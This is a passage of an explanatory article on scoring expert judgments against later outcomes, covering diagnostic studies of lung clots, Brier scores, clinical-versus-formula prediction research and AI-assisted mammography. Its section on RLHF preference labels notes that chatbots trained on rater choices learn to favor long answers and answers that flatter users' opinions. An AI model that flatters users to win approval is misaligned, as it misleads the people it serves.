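# Scoring expert judgments against outcomes that resolve later

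## What does it mean to score a judgment against a later outcome?

Outcome scoring measures how good a judgment was by comparing it with what later happened. People write down their conclusions while the answers are still unknown. Once the answers are known, a researcher works out how often the conclusions were right and how far off they were.

A Dutch study of blood clots in the lungs is a good example. These clots can kill, but their symptoms, such as breathlessness and pain on breathing in, also fit many milder complaints. Hendriksen, Lucassen and colleagues, in *Ruling Out Pulmonary Embolism in Primary Care* (2016), analyzed 598 patients whose family doctors suspected a clot. Each doctor rated the likelihood of a clot on a scale from 0% to 100%. All the patients then went to hospital for testing, and the researchers counted any clot found over the next three months. Seventy-three patients,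 or 12%, had one.

### The parts of the study

The doctors gave their estimates before the hospital tests. This order matters because people are bad at remembering what they predicted. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected experts' political forecasts for almost 20 years and found that many experts later overstated the probabilities they had given to events that happened, according to the online summary *Expert Political judgment*. The order also matters for language models, because their training data may include the result. In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) therefore asked managers and models about 30 crowdfunding projects that were still raising money, so that nobody could know the outcome.

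Researchers also need to define the outcome, the later fact against which the judgment is scored, in advance. Otherwise they can pick a convenient one afterwards. In *YEARS clinical decision rule for diagnosing pulmonary embolism*, Van Maanen, la Roi-Teeuw and colleagues (2025) set out which scan results would count as a clot. They also counted a leg clot visible on ultrasound and death from a clot. A blockage in one of the smallest lung arteries counted only if it required blood thinners. A patient with three uneventful months counted as clot-free. The medical term for this is the reference standard, meaning the test, biopsy or follow-up that doctors accept as settling whether a disease was present. Where no single test is enough, a panel of doctors can review each patient's course after a set time. *Symptom checkers*, an article on self-diagnosis software, calls this a "delayed-type reference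 standard".

The person being scored should also have no influence on the verdict. In *Predictive ability of an early diagnostic guess*, a study of chest pain, the doctors who confirmed each diagnosis after a year did not know the family doctor's first guess. In *Gender differences in presentation and diagnosis of chest pain in primary care*, the panel used the family doctor's initial diagnosis in reaching its decision. That may help a panel reach the right diagnosis, but it makes the verdict useless for scoring the family doctor, who could be "right" simply by having persuaded the panel. Sanders, Doust and Glasziou (2015) reviewed 31 studies in *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* and found that the most common risk of bias was that whoever read the reference standard already knew the earlier result. The lung-clot study has this weakness too, since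 nobody hid the family doctor's findings from the hospital.

Whether 77% is a good score also depends on what someone could have scored with less effort. That benchmark may be chance, the base rate (how often the event happens in the whole group), a layperson's score or a simple rule. Tetlock compared his experts with Berkeley undergraduates and with the policy of giving each of three possible outcomes the same probability. A simple rule is an explicit procedure, such as a points score or a short equation, that gives the same answer whoever applies it. The doctors' estimates were professional judgments, conclusions that a trained person reaches by weighing the facts in their head. Their benchmark was the Wells rule, which adds up points for signs such as a fast heartbeat, coughing up blood or an earlier clot.

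The doctors' estimates and the Wells scores in that comparison were not fully independent. The doctors wrote both on the same form, so one could have influenced the other. The Wells rule, though simple, also relies partly on professional judgment, because it awards 3 of its 12.5 points if the doctor thinks a clot is the most likely diagnosis.

### Counting right answers

The plainest measure is the hit rate, the share of judgments that turned out to be right. It works badly when one answer is much more common than the other. Van Maanen and colleagues tested a newer rule, YEARS, which combines three questions with a blood test. Only 41 of their 748 patients had a clot, a base rate of 5.5%. These are their results:

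| | Clot | No clot |
|---|---|---|
| Rule: needs a scan | 38 | 107 |
| Rule: clot ruled out | 3 | 600 |

The rule was right about 638 patients, or 85%. A doctor who told every patient they had no clot would have been right 94.5% of the time but missed all 41 clots.

Doctors therefore report two figures. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the judge correctly identifies (here 38 of 41, or 93%). Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom the judge correctly clears (here 600 of 707, or 85%). The doctor who always says "no clot" has perfect specificity and zero sensitivity. Only 26% of the patients whom the rule selected for a scan had a clot (38 of 145), which neither figure shows. The share was this low because patients without a clot outnumbered patients with one by 17 to 1, so a false-alarm rate of 15% produced 107 false alarms.

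Sensitivity and specificity depend on the cut-off the judge uses. If an estimate of 20% or more counts as "clot", the family doctors in the 2016 study had a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 36%. The Wells rule, with its usual cut-off and no blood test, had a sensitivity of 71% and a specificity of 76%. So the doctors missed fewer clots but raised many more false alarms. Which is better depends on how bad a missed clot is compared with an unnecessary trip to hospital, which these figures don't measure.

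Some judgments are choices between two options. Csaszar and colleagues asked which of two crowdfunding projects would raise more money, for every possible pair from a set of 30. The natural measure is pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in which the judge preferred the option that turned out better. Guessing gives 50%. So does always picking the first option, as long as the better option is equally likely to come first or second, so a judge can't score well by always giving the same answer, as the doctor who always says "no clot" can.

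### Scoring stated probabilities

A doctor who writes "70%" has given more information than one who writes "yes", and there are two different things to check.

Discrimination is how well the judge's probabilities separate cases where the event happens from cases where it does not. The usual measure is the area under the curve, or AUC. Here, it is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with a clot received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen patient without one, with a tie counting as half. This is a form of pairwise accuracy, and guessing again scores 0.5. The family doctors had an AUC of 0.77 and the Wells rule 0.80, with margins of error that overlap widely. The comparison slightly disadvantages the doctors. The study had 300 of them for 598 patients, so nearly every pair consists of patients seen by different doctors. A cautious doctor's 30% may mean the same as a bolder colleague's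 60%, whereas the Wells points mean much the same from one practice to the next.

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a judge is well calibrated, about one in ten of the cases they give a 10% probability should come true. The family doctors were poorly calibrated. Their median estimate of the probability of a clot was 33%, but 12% of the patients had one. Half the patients therefore received an estimate of 33% or more, so even if the rest had all received zero, the average would still have been above 16%.

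The AUC does not detect this error, because halving every estimate leaves the patients in the same order. A judge can also fail in the opposite way, by giving every patient 12%. If 12% of the group have the outcome, that judge is perfectly calibrated for the group as a whole but cannot tell one patient from another. The summary of Tetlock's project calls such a person a "fence sitter".

The Brier score combines both qualities in one number. Glenn Brier of the U.S. Weather Bureau proposed it in 1950 because forecasters were "playing the system": under the scoring schemes of the time, they could sometimes do better by forecasting something other than what they expected. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a score that gave them no reason to. In its modern form it is the average squared gap between the stated probability and what happened:

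Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

N is the number of judgments, pᵢ is the probability the judge stated in case i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. Zero is perfect, and 1 means complete certainty and complete error every time. (Brier's original version also added the squared gap for the event not happening, so its scores run from 0 to 2 and are double today's.)

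The table below shows a hypothetical judge who chooses between two options and picks the right one in 70% of cases. The picks stay the same throughout, and only the judge's confidence in them changes.

| Stated confidence | Penalty when right | Penalty when wrong | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.22 |
| 95% | 0.0025 | 0.9025 | 0.27 |
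| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.30 |

A judge whose picks are right 70% of the time scores best by stating 70% confidence. Slight overconfidence lowers the score only slightly, but a judge who states 95% scores worse than someone who always says 50%, even though the judge picks better than chance.

If the judge is right with frequency q and always states p, the average score is q(1 − q) + (p − q)². With q at 0.7, the first term is 0.21 whatever the judge says. The second term is the penalty for stating p when the true frequency is q. It is zero only when p equals q, so a judge does best by reporting confidence honestly. Brier wrote that a forecaster who puts down only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them "is fooling nobody but himself". At a stated confidence of 90%, this judge's average score is 0.25, the same as for saying 50% every time.

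Brier scores also depend on the base rate. Someone who knew only that 12% of the patients in the 2016 study had a clot, and predicted 12% for each of them, would have a Brier score of about 0.11. Predicting the base rate of 5.5% for each patient in the 2025 study would give about 0.05. Both scores look far better than the 0.21 of the judge in the table, but neither takes any skill. Brier scores from different sets of questions therefore can't be compared directly. It is more useful to compare a judge's score with the score from predicting the base rate for the same cases.

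### Preference labels, and why agreement is not accuracy

AI developers also collect human judgments on a large scale, usually with no later outcome to score them against. A preference label records which of two AI outputs a rater judged better. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes how the rater reads two answers to the same prompt and marks one, sometimes on a scale from "much better" to "much worse" that the developer later reduces to a plain choice. The developer uses many such labels to train a reward model, which scores outputs by how much people would be expected to like them, and then trains the chatbot to produce outputs that score highly. The chatbot therefore learns to produce what raters tend to favor. Lambert points out that the chosen answer is often not correct, because the rater only has to prefer it to the alternative, and both may be wrong.

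A common way to check labels is to compare people's judgments with each other, or a model's judgments with people's. This measures agreement, which is often what researchers mean when they report the "pairwise accuracy" of a reward model. *DualEval* (2026) reports 87.5% for one reward model on mathematics prompts, because the model preferred the same answer as the human rater in 105 of 120 pairs. The figure would be just as high if the raters had chosen the wrong solution every time. In what follows, pairwise accuracy always means accuracy against an outcome.

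Raters can agree because they are all right or because they all make the same mistake. Lambert lists several biases that get into preference data, including a preference for long answers and for answers that flatter the user's opinions. If ten raters always choose the longer answer, they agree perfectly, but their accuracy is only the share of pairs in which the longer answer is better. Adding an eleventh rater with the same habit or taking a majority vote wouldn't improve it, because voting cancels only errors that differ between raters. In *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026), 15 experts agreed strongly about which designs would win live tests but did no better than chance.

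Consistency over time has the same limit. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, give the example of a rater who takes "helpful" to mean "informative". Such a rater may give the same answers month after month while answering a different question from the one the developer asked.

Although high agreement between two raters does not guarantee any minimum accuracy, disagreement does limit how accurate they can be on average. If one answer in each pair really is better and the raters differ on 30% of the pairs, one of them is wrong each time they differ, so their average accuracy cannot exceed 85%.

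Scoring a judgment against a later outcome assumes that the judgment can be right or wrong. Whether a program runs, or whether a suggested diagnosis holds up three months later, does not depend on how many raters liked the answer. But if the question is which of two poems is more pleasing, readers' reactions may be the only fact there is, and their agreement is then most of what anyone could measure.

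## Do professionals predict people's behavior better than simple formulas?

Psychologists have scored professional judgments against later outcomes since the 1920s, usually comparing them with a formula's predictions. The formula does about as well as the professionals in roughly half the studies and clearly better in most of the rest, even though the professionals often know more about the people concerned.

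The earliest comparison that Grove and Meehl found for *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (1996) dates from 1928. The sociologist Ernest Burgess studied 3,000 prisoners whom Illinois had released on parole. For each prisoner, Burgess looked at 21 facts, such as age, type of crime and number of earlier offenses, and counted the ones that experts considered favorable. Three prison psychiatrists also predicted how the parolees would do. They were slightly better than the count at predicting success and much worse at predicting failure. They also left many cases undecided, while the count produced a prediction for every parolee.

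### Collecting facts and combining them

Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, made these comparisons into a research field with his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. He distinguished collecting facts about a person, from tests, interviews, records or observation, from combining those facts into a prediction. Either step can depend on human judgment or a fixed procedure. For example, a psychologist can form an impression from test scores, and a clerk can enter a nurse's remark that a patient is "withdrawn" into a formula. Meehl asked only whether a person or a formula combines the same facts better.

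In a 1941 study of electroshock treatment for schizophrenia, a researcher named Wittman drew up a 30-item scale to predict how patients would respond. Many of the items were psychiatrists' impressions, and some were highly speculative, such as whether the patient had an "anal" or an "oral" character. Wittman weighted the items by judgment after reading earlier studies. Based on the figures that Grove and Meehl reproduce, the scale predicted the response correctly for about 81% of the 343 patients, and the psychiatric staff did so for about 45%. The formula did far better even though it used much the same sort of information that the staff used every day. The study's design probably helped the staff, because a staff meeting decided afterwards how well each treatment had worked.

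In 1943 the psychologist Theodore Sarbin compared how well college counselors and a formula predicted students' college grades. The formula used only a student's aptitude test score and high school grades. The counselors had those too, along with more test results, a personality inventory, an eight-page form about hobbies and home life, and an interview with the student. The counselors predicted women's grades about as well as the formula did. For men, the formula explained 8 percentage points more of the variation in grades.

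By 1954, Meehl had found about 20 studies that compared professionals' predictions of people's behavior with a formula's. He scored only one in the professionals' favor, and a later critic corrected a statistical error in that study. After the correction, the formula did at least as well as the professionals in every study.

### What 136 studies found

*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) is a much larger meta-analysis, a study that pools the results of earlier ones. Grove and Meehl had described its methods in a 1996 article. The researchers looked for studies published in English since the 1920s that predicted human behavior or health, including medical diagnoses, and that reported the accuracy of at least one human prediction and one formula.

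The clinician and the formula also had to make predictions about the same people, since otherwise one might have had easier cases. For the same reason, the researchers left out comparisons in which only the clinicians could decline to answer. They accepted studies in which one side had extra information, as long as it also had everything the other side had. The clinicians had extra information in most of the studies, and the formula never did.

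The search produced 136 studies with 617 separate comparisons. The "clinicians" included psychologists, doctors, social workers, parole boards and admissions committees. The formulas ranged from a single cut-off on one test to early artificial intelligence programs.

The studies reported accuracy in different ways, so the researchers converted the results to a common scale and set a threshold for a notable difference. For most hit rates, the threshold is about 9 or 10 percentage points, for example 60% against 50%, or 79% against 70%.

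| Result | Studies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Formula notably better | 63 | 46% |
| About equal | 65 | 48% |
| Clinician notably better | 8 | 6% |

(The 1996 article summarized each study a little differently and counted 64, 64 and 8.) On average, the formulas were about 10% more accurate. Depending on the method of analysis, the formulas clearly won as few as 33% of the studies, and the clinicians as many as 16%. But if neither method were better, the 71 studies with a clear winner should have split about evenly, and 63 to 8 is much too lopsided for chance.

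Grove and colleagues then looked for conditions in which clinicians did better. Neither experience nor professional training made a significant difference. The formula's lead was larger when the information included a clinical interview, which the profession relies on.

The eight studies in which clinicians predicted better than the formula had no subject or profession in common. Clinicians had more information than the formula in seven of the eight, but they also had more in most of the 136 studies, and across the whole set it did not help them. Grove and Meehl attribute the eight results to a mixture of chance and extra information. Chance seems the more plausible of the two, since extra information did not help overall.

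Grove and Meehl count the 65 ties in favor of formulas because formulas are cheaper. Meehl once estimated that a case conference at a veterans' hospital cost at least 12 times as much as having a supervised clerk apply a formula. Cost is a fair reason for a hospital to choose the formula, but it does not show that the clinicians predicted badly, and a tie with a good formula can be a respectable score.

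### Mental health, hiring and admissions

Later reviews looked at particular professions. *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (Ægisdóttir et al., 2006) covered 67 studies of mental health practitioners from 56 years of research. The formulas were again somewhat more accurate, by 13% in the 48 comparisons that met the strictest standards. This only partly counts as independent confirmation, because the two reviews cover much of the same period and probably many of the same studies.

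The gap is larger in hiring. *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) analyzed 25 samples from 17 studies of employees and students. It measured accuracy by the correlation between predictions and outcomes, which is 0 when the two are unrelated and 1 when they line up perfectly.

They also corrected for a problem that makes formulas look more accurate than they are. When a researcher calculates the weights from one group of people, the formula partly fits chance patterns in that group and will predict less accurately for the next one. The first column below shows the estimated accuracy of a formula with weights from ample data. The second shows a stricter estimate, for an employer who calculates the weights from one sample and then uses them on new applicants.

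| Outcome | Formula | Formula, strict estimate | Professionals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| Promotion | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Results in job training | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| College or graduate grades | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Other academic success | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.46 |

Kuncel and colleagues describe the difference for job performance as an improvement of more than 50%, because 0.44 is 57% higher than 0.28. On the strict estimate, the improvement is 43%. These percentages compare correlations, not the number of good employees picked. If the scores follow bell curves, a correlation of 0.28 corresponds to a pairwise accuracy of about 59%, and 0.44 to about 65%. Both methods make many mistakes, but an employer who hires hundreds of people would notice the difference.

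The strict estimate removes the formula's lead for promotion and for other academic success. The result for training comes from only two samples. Job performance was measured by supervisors' ratings, so predictions of it were scored against other people's opinions.

Even so, the formula had the higher correlation in 24 of the 25 samples before any correction. The exception is a 1964 study of 38 graduate students, in which faculty ratings had a correlation of 0.74 and the formula 0.54. The professionals generally knew the jobs and organizations well, and they had often seen more information about the applicants than the formula used.

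### Why people combine facts badly

Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, argues that people are good at choosing which facts matter but poor at combining them. In one study Dawes cites, expert doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymphatic system. They coded features of each biopsy, then rated the overall severity of the disease. Their severity ratings had almost no relation to how long the patients survived, but a formula that combined the features they had coded did predict survival.

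Dawes gives another example that shows where the difficulty lies. Two people apply to graduate school. Applicant A has 750 on the admissions test and a grade average of 3.3. Applicant B has 680 and 3.7. Who is stronger? Simply adding the numbers would make the grades almost irrelevant, because test scores are so much larger. They first need a common scale. Dawes says that serious applicants have test scores between about 500 and 800 and grades between 3.0 and 4.0, so we can express each number as a position within its range:

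| | Test score | Grades | Equal-weight total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant A | 0.83 | 0.30 | 1.13 |
| Applicant B | 0.60 | 0.70 | 1.30 |

With equal weights, B comes out ahead. An admissions officer who gives the test twice the weight of grades would narrowly prefer A, by 0.66 to 0.63, while one who gives grades twice the weight of the test would prefer B, by 0.67 to 0.48. Either policy might be sensible. But if the same officer switches between them, perhaps because a high test score stands out in one file and good grades in the next, A's rating can move from 0.66 to 0.48 although nothing in the file has changed. This noise makes the officer's ratings less accurate on average.

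People do weight the same facts differently from one case to the next, as Kuncel and colleagues point out. They use a framework called the lens model, which the psychologist Egon Brunswik developed in the 1950s, to separate this problem from others. In its usual form, the correlation between a person's judgments and the outcomes is:

r = G × E × S + C × √(1 − E²) × √(1 − S²)

E is how well the best formula predicts the outcome from the available facts. S is the judge's consistency, or how closely the judgments follow one fixed set of weights. G is how well the judge's average weights match the best formula's weights. C is positive if the judge's departures from the fixed weights tend to be right where the best formula is wrong. It reflects the judge's added information, which is the information about the outcome that the judgment contains and the formula lacks.

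Suppose that E is 0.6, G is 0.9, S is 0.8 and C is zero. The judge's correlation with the outcome is then 0.43. Applying the judge's average weights the same way every time would raise S to 1 and the correlation to 0.54. The judge would need a C above about 0.22 to make up the difference with added information. In the research that Kuncel and colleagues cite, C is usually zero or very small.

*A Tutorial on Mechanical Decision-Making for Personnel and Educational Selection* (Meijer, Neumann and colleagues, 2020) argues that people build a coherent story about a candidate from weak evidence, such as an unstructured conversation, and then pay less attention to stronger evidence, such as test scores. Extra facts therefore give the judge more chances to make a mistake, which may explain why interviews don't help. An interview can still be useful if the interviewer scores it and the formula gives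 that score a fixed weight.

### Replacing judges with models of themselves

If inconsistency is the problem, a formula that copies a judge should predict better than the judge. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, tested this with 29 clinical psychologists. They judged whether each of 861 psychiatric patients was psychotic or neurotic, using the patient's 11 scores from a questionnaire. The outcome was a later diagnosis based on more extensive information.

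Goldberg first modeled each psychologist with a formula that predicted their ratings from the 11 scores. Goldberg didn't use the patients' actual diagnoses to build these models, so they could only reproduce how each psychologist tended to weight the scores. Goldberg then used the models to predict the diagnoses. The average correlation with the diagnoses was 0.28 for the psychologists and 0.31 for the models. The advantage was small, but by Dawes's count, 26 of the 29 models predicted better than the psychologist they were based on. (Grove and Meehl say that all 29 did, but Goldberg claims in the abstract only that the models were "generally more valid".) The result also held when Goldberg built the models on a small set of cases and tested them on new ones.

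Another study, at the University of Illinois, found a bigger effect. In it, 80 psychology graduate students predicted the first-year grades of 90 other students from 10 facts about each. Each judge's model predicted better than the judge did, and the average correlation with the actual grades was 0.50 for the models, compared with 0.33 for the judges. However, these judges were not experienced professionals.

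Dawes knew of only one published exception, in which bank loan officers predicted slightly better than models of their judgments. In this 1976 study, 43 loan officers looked at financial ratios for 60 firms and predicted which would go bankrupt within three years. They were right about 74% of the firms on average, and their models about 72%. But many of the ratios had very lopsided distributions, and when Goldberg reanalyzed the data to adjust for this, 72% of the models did better than the loan officers they were based on. Both the loan officers and their models did worse than a single ratio, assets to liabilities, which correctly classified 80% of the firms.

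### Equal weights

Why does a model of a judge do so well? One explanation is that it preserves the judge's expertise and removes the inconsistency. Dawes and a colleague, Bernard Corrigan, doubted that the judges' weights contained much expertise. They generated 10,000 formulas for each set of data with weights chosen at random. They fixed only the direction, so that better test scores, for example, always raised the prediction. They also tried giving every fact the same weight. These are the correlations with the outcome:

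| Prediction | Judges | Models of judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights, new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Illinois students' grades | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| The same grades, judged by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Oregon students' later faculty ratings | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

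Random weights did about as well as the judges' own weights, or better. So the judges' ideas about how much each fact mattered added little, and the models of judges seem to have succeeded mainly because they used relevant facts, counted each one in the right direction and applied them consistently.

Equal weights did better still. They can work well because moderate changes in the weights barely change the ranking. For example, if X and Y are unrelated facts, a formula that counts X double and one that counts Y double produce results with a correlation of 0.80. The correlation is even higher if the facts tend to go together, as test scores and grades do.

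The last column shows formulas whose weights were fitted to outcome data, tested on cases not used to set them. According to Dawes, fitted weights need 15 or 20 cases per fact to do better than equal weights. In the psychiatric study, which had 861 patients for 11 scores, fitted weights were clearly best. In the Illinois study, which had 90 students for 10 facts, equal weights were slightly better.

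The Oregon result in the bottom row is often cited, but it is much weaker evidence than the Illinois and psychiatric studies. An equal-weight formula using test scores, grades and the quality of the student's college had a correlation of 0.48 with later faculty ratings, compared with only 0.19 for the admissions committee's judgments. The committee's figure is based on just 23 of the 111 students because the committee kept changing its rating scale, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.24 to 0.56. The committee had also admitted all of these students, so its ratings of them would have varied less than its ratings of applicants in general, which tends to lower a correlation.

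One of Dawes's formulas predicts marital happiness by subtracting how often a couple fights from how often they make love. Of 30 couples who called themselves happy, 28 made love more often than they argued, while all 12 unhappy couples argued more often. The study included no predictions by marriage counselors or other professionals, so it shows only that a very crude formula can work.

Researchers also need to keep the outcome separate from the prediction. In a later study from Texas, a formula based on how often couples had sex and fought had a correlation of 0.81 with their happiness, about twice the 0.40 that Dawes's group had found in Oregon. But the Texas couples rated their happiness after keeping count, which may have affected their ratings. Harford (2026), in *The surprising power of simple predictions*, recommends asking about happiness first, since one woman decided to get a divorce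 after doing the count.

Meijer and colleagues warn that if one fact predicts the outcome strongly, and the others are weak predictors closely related to it, adding the others with equal weight can make the prediction worse. Grove and Meehl report that simple sums of raw scores did worse than weighted formulas across the 136 studies. This need not contradict Dawes, who puts the facts on a common scale before adding them and calls it "nonsensical" to do otherwise.

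### Did the studies favor the formulas?

The psychologist Robert Holt, a long-standing critic of Meehl's conclusion, objected that the studies' design favored formulas. The objection has some merit, because a researcher who fits a formula knows how earlier cases turned out, while a clinician may never learn what happened to most former patients. Goldberg's psychologists also had to work from questionnaire scores without meeting the patients, which is not how they would choose to make a diagnosis.

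But several results are hard to explain in this way. Equal-weight formulas don't use outcomes to set their weights, yet they still beat most judges. Sarbin's counselors did meet the students, and it didn't help. In an earlier study, Goldberg told judges after each of 861 cases whether they had been right, but they still did far worse than an equal-weight formula with four variables. No study in the meta-analysis gave the formula more information than the clinician.

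Averages may hide a few outstanding judges. In Goldberg's data, 5 of the 29 psychologists did better than the equal-weight formula, and none did better than the best fitted one. A second set of cases would be needed to tell whether those five were skilled or lucky.

Holt also suggested that prediction may not be a very important part of a clinician's work, which is more about understanding the patient. Dawes replied that understanding someone should bring at least some ability to predict what they will do. That seems right for a parole board or an admissions committee, whose decisions depend on a forecast, but it is less clear for a therapist deciding what to say next. Grove and Meehl answered that even the therapist expects one remark to work better than another. However, few of the studies tested predictions of that kind.

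Part of the objection still holds, because Grove and colleagues left out studies in which clinicians could decline to answer. This made the comparison fair case by case, but it also excluded a skill that may be valuable in practice, knowing when not to trust one's own judgment. Dawes's claim was also limited. In 1979 he could find no study in which clinicians did better than a formula when both used the same facts in codable form. Professionals might still do better when they notice something that no formula includes, such as the broken leg that keeps a regular moviegoer at home in Meehl's example.

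Many professionals say they use both methods. Grove and Meehl reply that this doesn't help when the two disagree, because a dental school, for example, can't both admit and reject the same applicant. Meijer and colleagues describe settling such cases by turning the professional's overall impression into a number and adding it to the formula. This usually makes the prediction neither better nor worse, unless the impression gets a large weight. The main benefit is that professionals feel more in control and may be more willing to use the formula.

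## How accurate are doctors' diagnoses when the disease is later confirmed?

Doctors do better against simple rules than the psychologists, counselors and admissions officers in the older studies did. On the same patients, doctors and rules usually miss about the same share of cases. Where they differ, the one that misses fewer cases also tends to raise more false alarms, which may only mean that its threshold for diagnosing disease is lower.

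### How medicine settles a diagnosis

Some diagnoses can be checked against a reference standard within days. An X-ray shows whether an ankle is broken, a laboratory can grow bacteria from a throat swab, and a pathologist can examine a biopsy under a microscope. An autopsy can reveal a disease that everyone missed, but most patients who die are not autopsied.

Diagnoses are harder to check when doctors send patients home, because a surgeon can't remove an appendix just to find out whether it was healthy. Sanders and colleagues include a study of 830 people with suspected appendicitis. If patients had surgery, the surgeon's findings and a laboratory examination of the appendix determined whether they had the disease. The researcher also reviewed medical records one to two years later, since a patient with untreated appendicitis would probably have come back.

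Researchers can check a diagnosis by following the patient over time if a missed disease would eventually become apparent. The follow-up must be long enough for that to happen, but short enough that new illnesses aren't counted as missed diagnoses. Studies of blood clots in the lungs usually follow patients for six weeks or three months, but breast cancer takes much longer to become apparent.

### Cancers that appear between screenings

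In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. If they clear a woman who has a tumor, doctors may find it before her next screening, which is usually 18 months to two years later. This is called an interval cancer. Interval cancers are useful for scoring the earlier reading because the radiologists' opinion doesn't affect whether the tumor grows.

In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) used interval cancers to test whether AI helps radiologists. They randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard screening by radiologists or to screening by radiologists with AI support. The AI system gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists read it, and marked suspicious areas for them. The detection rates below come from *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence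 in Screening Mammography*, a review that includes the trial.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The increases in detection and sensitivity were statistically significant, but the difference in interval cancers was not. There were 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, a 12% reduction with a 95% confidence interval from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. The researchers had set out to show only that AI support would not raise the number by more than 20%, and the result showed this.

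Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the total of those cancers and the interval cancers. With AI, it is 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55), or 80.5%. With standard reading, it is 73.8%, similar to the 70–72% that *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* gives for Germany's screening program.

But these figures probably overstate the radiologists' accuracy. The researchers assigned women to the two groups at random, so both should have had about the same number of cancers. Yet by the end of follow-up, doctors had found about 8.0 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 6.8 in the standard group. Unless this was chance, about 1.2 women per 1,000 in the standard group had a cancer that nobody had found yet. If the standard group also had 8.0 cancers per 1,000, standard reading found only 63% of them. Some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm,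 in which case missing them was no loss, but the trial's follow-up can't show how many.

Longer follow-up reveals more missed cancers. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* covers 115,973 British mammograms with 39 months of follow-up, long enough to include the next screening round. The first radiologist to read each mammogram had a sensitivity of 43.7%, compared with 54.1% for Google's AI system. The detection rates imply about 17 cancers per 1,000 women, more than twice as many as in Sweden. Follow-up explains only part of the gap in sensitivity between the two countries, because the groups of women differed and the British figure is for one radiologist rather than two.

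Not every interval cancer is a mistake, since some tumors are invisible or absent when the radiologist looks. Google's system flagged 25% of the British interval cancers on the earlier mammogram, but only about 6% of the women without cancer. So at least some of these tumors showed signs that a radiologist might have spotted.

### Doctors and rules on the same patients

The 31 studies that Sanders and colleagues collected tested 25 rules for 13 conditions, including lung clots, broken ankles and malaria. Each study had to compare doctors with a rule on the same patients, at about the same point in their care. The review's main measure of safety is the share of cleared patients who turned out to have the disease. If a doctor clears 200 patients and 6 of them have the disease, that share is 3%.

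The studies made 46 comparisons. The counts in the review imply this breakdown:

| | Rule raised fewer false alarms | About the same | Rule raised more false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule missed less disease | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Similar share missed | 9 | 17 | 10 |
| Rule missed more disease | 2 | 5 | 1 |

Rules missed a similar share of disease to doctors in 36 comparisons, a larger share in 8 and a smaller share in 2. In both of those 2, the rules also gave more false alarms. Rules did better on one type of error and no worse on the other in 9 comparisons, while doctors did so in 16. The two tied in 17, and in the remaining 4 each did better on one type of error.

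This gives doctors a slight lead, but the 46 comparisons are not independent. One pneumonia study, for example, compared four rules with the same set of doctors' decisions, so those decisions count four times.

Results counted as "similar" can also differ widely, because the term only means that the difference was not statistically significant. Many studies had too few ill patients to detect a difference. In one study counted as similar, 15 of 310 adults with sore throats had a streptococcal infection. Doctors would have left 7 of the 15 untreated, while one of the rules would have left none untreated. In another, on leg clots, a points score missed 8 of 28 clots when junior doctors calculated it, while doctors judging without the score missed none.

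Sanders and colleagues judged 27 of the 31 studies to have a high or unclear risk of bias in at least two of four areas. Researchers often calculated a rule's result afterwards, when they may have known who was ill, which would help the rule. In most comparisons, though, the doctors recorded symptoms on a standard form, which may have helped the doctors by making them more thorough than usual.

Schriger, Elder and Cooper (2017), in *Structured Clinical Decision Aids Are Seldom Compared With Subjective Physician Judgment*, searched 18 years of the journal *Annals of Emergency Medicine*. They found 171 articles that evaluated an aid to doctors' decisions, from a single blood test to a formal rule. In 131 of them, the researchers had collected new data and so could have asked the doctors for their own judgment, but only 15 compared the aid with that judgment. Schriger and colleagues found another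 6 comparisons in other publications. The aid was better than the doctors in 2 of the 21 comparisons.

This support is only partly independent, because five of the studies in the review by Sanders and colleagues appeared in the same journal during those years. "Not better" also includes ties. The low number of comparisons is itself a problem, because it means researchers mostly tested aids without checking whether doctors needed them.

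### Where to draw the line

One method can look much more careful than another even if both are equally good at distinguishing patients who have the disease from those who don't. In two large studies of emergency patients with a suspected lung clot, for example, doctors estimated the probability of a clot, and the researchers counted any estimate of 15% or more as positive. About 7% of the patients had a clot.

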